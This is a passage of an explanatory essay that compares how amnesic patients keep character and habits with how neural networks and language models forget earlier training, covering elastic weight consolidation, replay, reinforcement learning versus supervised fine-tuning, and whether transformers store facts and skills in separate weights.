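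Feinstein thinks the sadness persisted because the patients did not know its cause and so could not come to terms with it. Merel Kindt, who studies the treatment of fearful memories, told National Geographic that the experimenters could easily have tested this by giving patients a reason for their sadness, but had not (*Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*). Guzmán-Vélez later found the same lingering sadness in people with Alzheimer's disease, including some who remembered nothing of the films (*Feelings without memory in Alzheimer disease*). A mood that lasts half an hour is a state, not a disposition, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about values. But they show that an experience can keep affecting how people feel after they have forgotten it.

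### Character change without amnesia

Brain damage that spares memory for events often still changes character, which suggests that character does not depend mainly on such memory. People with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobes, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, above the eyes, often have normal intelligence, but they fail to learn from their mistakes. Turnbull and colleagues describe patients who repeatedly enter unsuitable relationships and business agreements, often losing their careers and savings.

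On the gambling task, most frontal patients keep choosing the bad decks, though many come to understand that those decks are bad. Researchers have described this as a mismatch between what the patients correctly say and what they do. Asking a frontal patient which deck is better would therefore reveal little about which deck the patient will choose. Boswell did almost the reverse, choosing sensibly between people he could not remember.

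Frontal damage doesn't always change a person's character. D.A. stayed warm and gregarious despite losing tissue in the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the ventromedial region. But marked personality changes are common in frontotemporal dementia. Juskenaite and colleagues note that patients have no major memory impairment in the early stages but are usually unaware of how much their personality has changed. People with early Alzheimer's disease have much worse memory but judge their own traits far more accurately.

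Later in frontotemporal dementia, memory can be impaired as well as character. The patients in *Who am I?*, a study of their sense of self, recalled an average of 6.2 words from a list of 16, compared with 11.2 for healthy people. Researchers therefore cannot treat every case of the disease as a loss of character with memory intact.

Damage to the hippocampus can also change personality. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* reports how close relatives of five patients thought the patients had changed since their illness. On average, the largest changes were that the patients had become more easily overwhelmed and more dependent, though the answers varied widely. The paper compares these ratings with published ratings of patients with ventromedial frontal damage, who tended to be more irritable and less emotional. Both injuries seem to change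 personality, but in different ways. Some of the change after hippocampal damage may be a reaction to the memory loss, since a person who cannot remember the morning has good reason to feel overwhelmed and depend on others.

The frontal patients, together with K.C., W.J. and H.C., support only the conclusion that people can keep a trait without remembering the episodes that formed it. They do not show that the brain stores traits as habits. W.J. and K.C. probably relied on semantic memory, a form of declarative memory, for what they knew about themselves. The habit learning that Knowlton and colleagues studied depends on the neostriatum, whereas the clearest changes in character follow damage to the frontal lobes. Habit could still play a role, because the two regions are closely connected, but none of these studies tested for one.

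### Moral judgement

*Neurodegeneration and Identity* compared patients with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that mainly affects movement. To people close to them, patients seemed to have become a different person chiefly when the disease had affected their moral behaviour. Frontotemporal dementia had the greatest effect on this impression, and amnesia had no measurable effect. Nina Strohminger, who led the study, told the Association for Psychological Science that most other changes in personality did not make patients seem like different people either (*How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*). The study measured how patients appeared to others and did not test their moral judgement directly, but it suggests that moral character can change separately from the rest of a personality.

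Amnesic patients' concern for others may not be fully intact. In *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia*, patients filled in questionnaires about their own empathy and scored lower than healthy people on some measures. These questionnaires partly rely on people remembering how they have behaved, so poor memory could have distorted the patients' answers. But their relatives largely agreed with them, and in several cases rated them slightly lower than they had rated themselves.

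Few studies have tested moral judgement directly. The study that collected relatives' ratings of five patients also found that people with hippocampal damage gave more deontological answers to moral dilemmas, more often keeping to a rule against harming someone even when breaking it would have led to a better overall result. They also had stronger emotional responses during these decisions, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a later review based partly on skin conductance measurements.

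This could mean that the patients' values had changed, or that their values were the same and only their way of reaching a decision had changed. Amnesia often makes it hard to imagine events as well as to remember them. K.C., for instance, could not picture future personal experiences. Patients who struggle to imagine the results of an action may rely more on how the action itself makes them feel. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the same patients' answers from before their illness.

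## How later training overwrites earlier learning

The amnesic patients lost memories because injury or disease had damaged their brains. An artificial neural network can lose what it has learned just by learning something else. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (Squire's collaborator on the mirror-reading study) demonstrated this in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 sums that add one to a single digit, such as 1 + 6 and 4 + 1, until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that add two.

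*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a network that learned one set of sums and was then trained on another. Within five learning trials on the new sums, its score on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth the network got none of them right. Researchers call this sharp loss catastrophic forgetting.

People also forget old material when they learn something that conflicts with it, but more slowly than networks do. In a 1959 experiment, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for example) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first pairs gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, and it again forgot the first pairs abruptly.

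These results don't fit the habit hypothesis. The network had practised the first sums until it made no mistakes, but the practice did not protect them. Time did not cause the loss either, because a network's weights stay the same when nobody trains it. *ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the age of a fact in a language model by the number of later edits to the model, and defines the fact's half-life as the number of edits after which accuracy falls to half its starting level.

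### Why one update can undo another

Call the old task A and the new task B, with losses L_A and L_B. One training step on B changes the weights by −η∇L_B, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the step is small, the effect on the old task is approximately

ΔL_A ≈ −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

The dot product multiplies the two slopes weight by weight and adds up the results. When it is positive, broadly the same change to the weights helps both tasks, so training on B also improves A. When it is negative, training on B makes A worse. When it is zero, the slopes are at right angles (orthogonal), and a small step on B leaves A almost unchanged.

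A model that has fully learned A is at a minimum of L_A, where the slope is zero. The formula then predicts no change, and the curvature of the loss determines what happens:

ΔL_A ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H_A Δθ

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, and H_A, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how sharply L_A curves in each direction. The weights can move a long way in a flat direction without raising L_A, but even a short move in a sharply curved direction can raise it a lot. Both formulas are reliable only for small steps. French describes "weight cliffs", places where moving even a short distance radically disrupts earlier learning.

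A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. It multiplies each weight by the matching input and adds the results. With weights (1, 0), it answers 1 to the input (1, 0), which is correct for task A. Task B requires it to answer 0 to the input (0.6, 0.8), but it answers 0.6. The smallest weight change that fixes this subtracts 0.6 times the new input from the weights, which gives (0.64, −0.48). The model now answers B correctly, because 0.64 × 0.6 and 0.48 × 0.8 cancel out. But its answer to the old input has fallen from 1 to 0.64, although training on B never included that input.

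The old answer fell by 0.36, which is the size of the error on B (0.6) times the overlap between the two inputs (their dot product, also 0.6). If B's input had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero, and the model could have learned any answer to B without affecting A. The curvature formula gives a consistent result. If the loss is half the squared error, L_A curves only in the direction of the first weight, so changing the second weight by 0.48 has no effect on L_A, and the change in the first weight raises it by ½ × 0.36², or about 0.065.

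In larger networks, new learning disrupts earlier learning when different inputs produce overlapping patterns of internal activity. Early attempts to prevent forgetting mostly tried to reduce this overlap, for instance by letting only a few units respond strongly to each input. French reports that this helped, but that the networks generalised less well to new examples. Shared weights let a network apply what it learned from one example to another, but they also let a correction alter responses it was not meant to change. E.P.'s durable but inflexible object habits showed a similar trade-off, though nothing suggests that the cause was the same.

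Large language models are less prone to catastrophic forgetting than McCloskey and Cohen's network. French cites McRae and Hetherington, who found that this forgetting disappeared in highly regular domains if they first trained the network on a random sample from the domain. New examples then resembled what the network had already learned, so they required little change. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites similar findings for larger pretrained networks. But pretraining doesn't eliminate forgetting. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning lowered language models' general-capability scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points.

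### Protecting the weights that matter

The two-weight model could have learned B without losing A, because the weights (1, −0.75) give the correct answer to both inputs. These weights are further from the starting point, at a distance of 0.75 instead of 0.6, but the move is entirely in the direction that doesn't affect A. Ordinary training on B doesn't favor this solution, because its loss contains no information about A.

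Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a way to supply that information. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how important each weight is to the old task using the Fisher information matrix, which *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) writes as

F = E[∇log p(y | x, θ) ∇log p(y | x, θ)ᵀ]

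Here p(y | x, θ) is the probability that the model gives to the answer y for the input x, and E is an average over data from the old task. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many for a large network, so the method keeps only the diagonal:

F_i = E[(∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)²]

A large F_i means that a slight change to weight i would greatly alter the probabilities of the model's answers. Near a minimum, the Fisher matrix matches the curvature of the loss, but it is cheaper to compute because it requires only slopes. When the model learns B, elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the loss:

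L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

where θ*_A,i is the value of weight i after learning A, and λ sets how much the old task matters. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights. In the two-weight example, F is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second (if we treat the model's answer as the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1). The penalty holds the first weight in place and leaves the second free, so training ends at (1, −0.75).

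Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on handwritten digits. Each task shuffled the pixels of every image in a different fixed way, so the network had to learn to recognise the digits anew. With ordinary training, the network forgot earlier tasks. Penalising changes to all the weights equally reduced the forgetting but left the network unable to learn the next task properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned the new tasks and kept the old ones. The researchers also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, returning to each game several times. An agent could learn to play several games with elastic weight consolidation, but never more than one without it.

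The method imitates a process in the brain. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow larger and stronger, and they stay enlarged for months while it learns other things. If experimenters erase only those synapses, the mouse loses the skill. These experiments suggest one way a skill could survive conflicting training, which the studies of amnesic patients did not test.

Elastic weight consolidation protects only behaviour that someone has chosen to measure, because it needs examples of the old task to estimate the Fisher matrix. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model usually doesn't have the data used to train it to refuse, so refusals are usually protected only to the extent that they don't overlap with the new task.

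### Replay and the role of the hippocampus

A simpler remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. Training the two-weight model on both inputs together moves it toward (1, −0.75), the only weights that satisfy both, without anyone having to work out which weight matters. Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the number of stored examples has to grow with the number of tasks.

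Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, worked out what replay achieves in a simplified model. Suppose that a model produces its old behaviour with probability β and its new behaviour otherwise, and that the two never produce the same output. If the training data contain only the new behaviour, the loss is

L = log(1 / (1 − β)) + a term for how well the model fits the new behaviour

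The first term of the loss is 0.69 when the model shows the old behaviour half the time (β = 0.5), 0.11 when it does so a tenth of the time, and zero only when it never does. Supervised fine-tuning on new data therefore drives β towards zero, even if the model can still produce the old behaviour perfectly. This resembles spurious forgetting, in which earlier learning is still stored but the model no longer accesses it. If a share λ of the training examples shows the old behaviour, the loss is lowest when β equals λ, so making 5% of the examples replays of the old behaviour preserves it 5% of the time.

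This simplified model has no prompts, whereas a language model can respond to one kind of request in the old way and another in the new way. So training it on recipes need not make it less likely to refuse to help with a weapon. The result applies most directly when the language model treats old and new requests as the same kind, and experiments are needed to find out when it does.

How well replay works also depends on which data the trainers mix in. *CapTrack* (2026) compared post-training on legal material with post-training on a large general collection of instructions and preferences. The general data slightly increased forgetting in mathematics and reasoning but made the models cope better with changes in the form of a prompt, and it had no consistent advantage overall. A broad mixture of ordinary examples apparently doesn't preserve a behaviour as well as examples of that behaviour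 would.

In 1995, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed that the brain relies on a form of replay. According to their theory of complementary learning systems, the neocortex resembles a network with shared weights. It learns what many experiences have in common, but has to learn slowly, because rapid changes would overwrite earlier learning. The hippocampus stores individual experiences quickly and keeps them more separate, then reactivates them over a long period, mixed with other experiences, so that the neocortex can learn them in small steps.

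Consolidation could explain Ribot's law, and the theory offers a reason why it takes so long. The theory also fits the fact that H.M. gradually learned the layout of his bungalow, since the neocortex should still be able to learn slowly without the hippocampus.

French describes a rat experiment that suggests why mixing tasks during training matters. Rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 seconds again. They were no faster at switching back to 40 seconds than they had been at switching to 8, and French found no sign that the original training helped them relearn. Other rats learned both intervals during the same training period. When the experimenters later used only one interval at a time, these rats switched quickly between them. French considers it reasonable to conclude that the first group had completely lost the original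 interval. Rats have a hippocampus too, so having one evidently doesn't prevent every such loss.

A language model has the shared weights that the theory attributes to the neocortex, but no second system that replays old material during fine-tuning. A short run on a hundred examples is the kind of rapid, unmixed learning that, according to the theory, risks overwriting earlier learning, so Llama's loss of something in 25 updates is unsurprising. The theory doesn't predict that refusals in particular would be lost.

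### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Post-training methods differ in how much they make a model forget. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a larger robot-control model on picking up a can. They used either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and trained dozens of models with different settings to find each method's best trade-off between learning the new task and retaining older abilities. As the models improved at the new task, their scores on older tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after mathematics training.

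*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in other models. The table gives the results in percentage points. Losses are averages over tasks the training did not target, including two tests of safety behaviour. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
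|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

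Both groups attribute the difference to reinforcement learning's use of on-policy data, meaning answers the model has just written itself. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether learning from wrong answers was the cause instead. Models trained by reinforcement learning on only their own correct answers still forgot little, while models trained on both correct and incorrect answers from outside sources forgot about as much as they did with supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original model and found little difference in most cases.

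To limit forgetting, the training answers also have to be recent. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on correct answers it had written before training began, it still forgot a great deal. Supervised fine-tuning caused mild forgetting or none when they collected new answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain these results by how far training moves the model from its earlier behaviour. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

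KL(π₀ ‖ π) = E[log(π₀(y | x) / π(y | x))]

Here π₀ is the old model, π is the new one, and the average is over the old model's answers to prompts from the new task. The divergence is zero if both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model gives less probability to answers that were likely under the old one. Calculating it requires no data from the old tasks, so it would be a convenient warning of forgetting if it were reliable.

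Suppose a network has to say whether a digit is even, and any even digit counts as a "yes". Shown a 4, it initially gives a probability of 40% to "4", 10% to "8" and 50% to odd digits. Reinforcement learning rewards both "4" and "8", so the model can shift to 80% and 20%, keeping the 4-to-1 ratio between them. A supervised dataset might instead label the image "8" every time, which would train the model out of the correct answer it initially gave most often. Both models would be right every time, but the second would be much further from its initial probabilities.

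Shenfeld and colleagues tested the explanation on a task of this kind. They trained a small network on digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on whether digits were even or odd and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% for the total change in the weights and 58% for a version that used the Fisher matrix to emphasize important weights. They also calculated the set of correct labels closest to the network's original answers, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the choice of algorithm, at least in a small network.

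The evidence for language models is weaker. The same measure explained 71% of the variation in Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model experiments, and Chen and colleagues found that the relationship did not always hold. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), greater divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset, but on another it was often associated with less forgetting of how to follow instructions. Each of these comparisons used only six data points.

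*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) examined attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. After training on science questions, the supervised model still used 59.0% of the heads that the original had relied on for the task, and the reinforcement learning model used 72.5%. The reinforcement learning model also forgot less, even though its KL divergence was larger. However, it had started from the supervised model, so the comparison is between stopping after supervised training and continuing with reinforcement learning.

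Joshi, Srebro and Malach (November 2026) cast doubt on the contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, they argue that much of the forgetting researchers blame on supervised fine-tuning comes from the training settings. They repeated the case in which Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting, training Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge. With a lower learning rate and fewer examples per update, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task and caused essentially no loss elsewhere. When they trained a Qwen model to use tools, gentler settings lowered its score on the new task by about one point but prevented a loss of more than nine points on the old ones.

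Researchers usually choose the settings that give the best score on the new task. In Joshi and colleagues' science experiment, this choice raised the score on the new task by 2.2 points but lowered scores on the old ones by a further 7.1. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but their model then learned less, even with more training. Joshi and colleagues' models may have learned more because they were also trained with smaller batches, which allow more updates in the same number of passes through the data.

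Gentle settings did not prevent forgetting on every task. On questions from the American bar exam, supervised fine-tuning at its best balance gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on older tasks. An on-policy method, which trains the model on its own answers with guidance from a copy that is given the correct answer, gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. On-policy training therefore still seems to have an advantage on some tasks, and it was less sensitive to the choice of settings. Joshi and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning mainly with this method, so it is still unclear how reinforcement learning would do in a similarly thorough comparison.

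Joshi and colleagues tested old abilities that included refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Scores dropped mostly on tests where the model had to write its own answer, including these two, while multiple-choice scores were fairly stable. Neither the distance the weights had moved nor the loss on the new task predicted the drop. The damage that one fine-tuning run does to refusals therefore depends partly on its settings, and this may be true of the run that removed most of Llama's refusals.

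Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting too, especially over long runs. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that prolonged training on hard problems could make a model forget how to solve easy ones. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) reports that open reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning got worse at perceiving images and staying faithful to their sources, and proposes replay as a remedy.

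### What later training leaves alone

A behaviour should persist if new training doesn't change the weights it depends on, or changes them only in directions that don't affect it. In Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's simplified model, an old behaviour with separate weights stays unchanged while the new one changes, though the model may stop producing the old one. The same mathematics applies to a useful refusal and a bad habit picked up in pretraining.

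Training can change a behaviour even when the new training data leaves it out. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning that scores several answers to each problem against their average. Once every answer to a problem is correct, that problem no longer contributes to the updates. But updates from other problems still change the weights, and the model can start getting the mastered problem wrong again.

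It is also hard to predict which behaviours a dataset will affect. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, tried to remove skills from Llama 2 7B. For each of 21 tasks, they first trained the model on correct answers and then on random answers to the same questions. On some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model also lost the skill on new questions. On others, including science questions, it gave random answers to the training questions but still answered very similar new ones correctly.

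Training on random answers to science questions damaged the model's ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another, although that task was not in the data. A developer who tries to train away an unwanted behaviour might therefore remove it only in the situations that the training covered, and also lose a useful behaviour in a situation that nobody thought to test.

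## Whether language models store facts and skills separately

Amnesia can spare a skill because the damage is in one part of the brain and the skill depends mostly on other parts. Fine-tuning could spare a disposition for the same reason only if the model stored facts in some of its weights and skills in others.

The transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, does contain different kinds of weights. Each of its layers has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. For every token, the attention block computes a query, a key and a value, and combines them as follows:

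output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V W_O

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns the match between queries and keys into shares that add up to one. The query and key weights (QK) therefore determine which parts of the text the model draws on, while the value and output weights (VO) determine what information it takes from them. Earlier research had linked the feed-forward blocks to stored facts and attention to step-by-step computation.

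### Random sequences and graph search

In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how far this division goes. They trained a transformer with 25 million weights from scratch, so they knew exactly what it had learned.

The "facts" were 196,000 meaningless sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. No rule predicts such a sequence, so a model can only memorise it. A blind guess at the next token costs log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, while a certain and correct prediction costs none. Peng and colleagues measured memory by the number of bits saved:

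bits stored = Σ max(0, 63 × 11 + Σ log₂ p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, and the inner sum covers the 63 tokens after the first. A perfectly memorised sequence counts for 693 bits. The collection contained about 1.5 times as much information as the model could hold. The model stored 3.6 bits per weight, or about 90 million bits in total.

The skill was breadth-first search, which checks all the nearest points before moving further out. Given a description of a graph (32 points joined by links), the model had to list the links this search follows from one point to another. It got every step right on 93% of graphs it had never seen.

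Peng and colleagues then trained some copies of this model on depth-first search, which follows one path as far as possible before turning back, and others on a new set of random sequences. In each run, they updated one kind of weight and froze the rest. The feed-forward blocks contain 15.7 million weights, compared with 4.2 million each for QK and VO, so they also tried updating only a random sample of about 4.2 million feed-forward weights.

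| Weights updated | New skill: searches fully correct | Old facts kept after learning the skill | New facts: bits per updated weight | Old skill kept after learning the facts, token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK | 91.2% | 54% | 1.54 | 22.8% |
| VO | 91.2% | 19% | 2.30 | Almost none |
| Feed-forward, all | 90.5% | 28% | 2.80 | 49.0% |
| Feed-forward, sample | About 86% | 39% | 2.70 | 59.5% |

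Attention weights learned the new skill better, and feed-forward weights learned the new facts better. Peng and colleagues correctly call this a double dissociation, but the gap was much larger for facts than for the skill. With all the feed-forward weights available, the model came within a point of the best score on the new skill. Multiplying bits per weight by the number of weights gives about 44 million bits for the feed-forward blocks and 6.5 million for the query and key weights (QK).

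Training the QK or VO weights taught the model the new search equally well, but VO training erased about four-fifths of the old facts, while QK training erased less than half. Training VO was also less effective than training the feed-forward weights for storing new facts, yet it damaged the old ones more. So changing the weights that learn a type of material best does not necessarily do the most damage to existing material of that type.

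After learning new facts, the model no longer completed a single breadth-first search correctly, whichever weights the researchers updated. The last column of the table shows how often the model still got the next token right when they gave it the correct earlier steps. Errors on single tokens add up quickly in a long answer. A model that gets each token right 60% of the time would get ten in a row right about once in 165 attempts.

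Amnesia suggests the opposite, that the skill would survive and the facts would disappear. Part of the contrast comes from the scoring, because a half-remembered sequence scores some bits while a half-correct search scores zero. But the skill would still be gone for anyone who needs the whole search.

### Storage and access

To locate an ability, Peng and colleagues reset one kind of weight to random values, retrained the whole model and measured how quickly the ability returned. They could not locate it by removing weights, because removing any one kind destroyed both abilities.

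Breadth-first search recovered fastest after the feed-forward weights were reset, more slowly after the value and output (VO) weights were reset, more slowly still after the query and key (QK) weights were reset, and slowest after VO and QK were reset together. The feed-forward weights do not learn this skill especially quickly, so the fast recovery, a form of savings, suggests that most of the skill had survived in the attention weights.

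To test facts, the researchers used a model that had learned only random sequences. After the reset, they retrained it on a tenth of the sequences and tested it on the rest. It could not work out the test sequences from the ones it saw in retraining, so anything it recovered must have survived the reset. When the collection was small, the model recovered none of the test sequences after a feed-forward reset, but 42% of the information in them after a QK reset and 35% after a VO reset. That information had stayed in the feed-forward weights, and the model had lost only its means of retrieving it.

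Access was harder to restore for larger collections. With the largest, the model recovered only about 1.8% after a QK or VO reset. Retraining on the tenth for too long eventually erased the rest.

When the researchers mixed 1% of the old sequences into the depth-first search training, the share of facts that survived rose from 19% to 76% for VO training, from 28% to 56% for feed-forward training, and from 54% to 80% for QK training. Much of the damage from changing VO was therefore spurious forgetting.

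### The same test on a pretrained model

Random sequences are not much like knowledge about the world, so Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained model. The skills were predicting the output of a computer program, turning a conversation into a command for another program, and answering from a supplied passage even when it contradicted what the model had learned. The facts were answers to general knowledge questions.

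Training only the query-key attention weights raised accuracy on program outputs to 29.4%, compared with 29.2% for the value-output weights and 21.1% for the feed-forward weights. But the model learned only 1.0% of the new facts through query-key training, compared with 92.2% through feed-forward training. With query-key training alone, the model looks rather like an amnesic patient, able to learn a skill but hardly any facts.

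This resemblance depends on freezing the other weights, which full fine-tuning does not do. After learning to predict program outputs, the model kept about 67% of its old factual knowledge if only the QK weights had changed, 33% if only the VO weights had, 7% if only the feed-forward weights had, and 5% if all of them had. Any specialisation among the weights did not protect the facts when all of them changed.

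Skills did better here than in the synthetic test. After learning new facts through its feed-forward weights, Qwen kept most of its performance on two of the three skills, but not on following the supplied passage. Peng and colleagues suggest that learning more facts strengthened the knowledge the model was supposed to set aside. This skill is the closest thing they tested to a disposition, because the model has to favour the passage over its stored knowledge. It seems to have suffered because the new training favoured stored knowledge, which has little to do with whether it counts as a fact or a skill. This is a single task in a small model, and they did not test refusals, personas or values.

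### Dissociations in a single network

As Davies warned, even a clear double dissociation would not prove that a model has separate memory systems. A standard illustration is two patients with reading disorders, C.A.V. and P.W. C.A.V. could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while P.W. could read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced the same pattern by damaging a network that had no separate components for abstract and concrete words, so the pattern does not prove that the brain has them.

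The network learned to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings, which it represented as sets of features. It also had "clean-up" connections that corrected a roughly right meaning to the nearest one it had learned. Damage to the direct route from spelling mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the clean-up connections mainly impaired concrete ones, even though the network used both sets of connections for every word. Bullinaria explains in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that concrete words had more features and so made more use of the clean-up connections, while abstract words depended more on the direct route.

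Bullinaria thinks the remaining disagreement with Plaut is mostly about whether to call the two damaged places "modules". The same question applies to the transformer that Peng and colleagues trained. Its distinct parts contribute unequally to facts and skills, but both depend on every part.

Dissociations can also appear by accident. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that the apparent double dissociations in its single-mechanism network are just the two tails of a bell curve of performance. Bullinaria adds that small networks are prone to such accidents because each unit has so much influence. Chance is unlikely to explain the learning results of Peng and colleagues, who averaged their synthetic runs over three random starts and found the same preferences in Qwen.

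McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, produced a more extreme contrast with a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it got 75% of regular verbs right and 22% of irregular ones. In another version, they left the network intact but hid the regular ending from it 60% of the time, as if a child had failed to hear it. That network got 38% of regular verbs right and 97% of irregular ones. McClelland and Lupyan don't defend this as a realistic model of children with language difficulties. But it shows that a change in the training data can produce one half of a double dissociation, so differences in what fine-tuned models have lost may not reflect separate mechanisms.

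### One memory system or several

Some psychologists have made a similar objection to the research on amnesia. Knowlton and Squire found that amnesic patients could learn a category of dot patterns about as well as healthy people but were poor at recognising which patterns they had seen. Nosofsky and Zaki, in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals* (1998), accounted for both results with a single store of examples.

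In models of this type, the similarity between a new pattern and a stored one is

s = e^(−cd)

where d is the distance between the patterns and c is the sensitivity of memory. Suppose that a new member of the category is at distance 1 from a stored pattern and an unrelated pattern is at distance 5. If c is 2, the stored pattern matches itself about seven times as well as the new member does, which makes recognition easy. If c falls to 0.4, the ratio drops to 1.5, and recognition becomes hard. But the new member still matches five times as well as the unrelated pattern, so the person can still tell what belongs to the category. One weakened memory could therefore look like a lost system and a spared one.

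Nosofsky and Zaki also tested healthy people after a delay, which reduced the sensitivity of their memories. The effect closely matched the difference between amnesic patients and healthy people.

Patient E.P. is difficult for this account. He learned the dot-pattern category normally although his recognition was no better than chance, as Poldrack and Foerde (2008) point out in *Category learning and the memory systems debate*. If a single memory served both tasks and was weak enough to abolish recognition, category learning should have suffered at least a little. The account could still hold if people learn the category from the test itself, as *Learning About Categories in the Absence of Training* suggests they might. Healthy people who had seen no patterns, but believed that some had been shown too briefly to notice, still sorted the test patterns better than chance. A later experiment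 compared people with Alzheimer's disease who had studied the category with others who had not. Some learning took place during the test, but not enough to explain how well those who had studied the category did.

Knowlton and colleagues found a double dissociation between amnesia and Parkinson's disease, which is a further obstacle for single-system theories because weakening a single memory system cannot produce both patterns. Nosofsky and Zaki suggested that people with Parkinson's disease might instead have trouble choosing a response. But these patients learned a version of the weather task normally when they watched which cards went with which weather, and had difficulty only when they had to guess and learn from feedback. Poldrack and Foerde argue that a single-system theory that adds deficits to explain such results is no simpler than a theory with several systems.

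Brain scans also support the idea of several memory systems. In one study, healthy young adults learned to predict the weather from two sets of cards, one learned normally and the other while counting tones. They later predicted about equally well from both sets. Their accuracy was related to activity in the medial temporal lobe for the first set and in the striatum, the region that Parkinson's disease affects, for the second. The same score can apparently come from different systems, and this could also be true of two models with the same refusal rate.

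In *Robust habit learning in the absence of awareness* (Bayley, Frascino and Squire, 2005), the amnesic patients E.P. and G.P. chose well between paired objects but could not sort the same objects. If they had simply had a weaker version of ordinary memory, their success with the pairs should have carried over at least partly to the sorting test. This is perhaps the most direct purely behavioural evidence against that explanation.

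The evidence for several memory systems also has weak points. Poldrack and Foerde acknowledge that memory tests rarely depend on only one system, and that the systems interact and may compete. They also discuss younger amnesic patients who were impaired on the weather task, though the healthy people in that study may have gained an advantage by memorising the cards. *Learning strategies in amnesia* (2008) reports that amnesic patients had good explicit knowledge of how such a task worked, which the usual account does not predict.

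### Amnesia as a changed learning rate

Another single-system explanation is that amnesia changes how far each experience alters what a person expects. A simple learning rule is

W_new = W + R(S − W)

where W is the strength of an expectation, S is what happened (1 or 0) and R is the learning rate. The psychologist David Shanks and colleagues proposed that amnesic patients have a low rate. A single event would then leave almost no trace, while hundreds of trials could still build up a skill.

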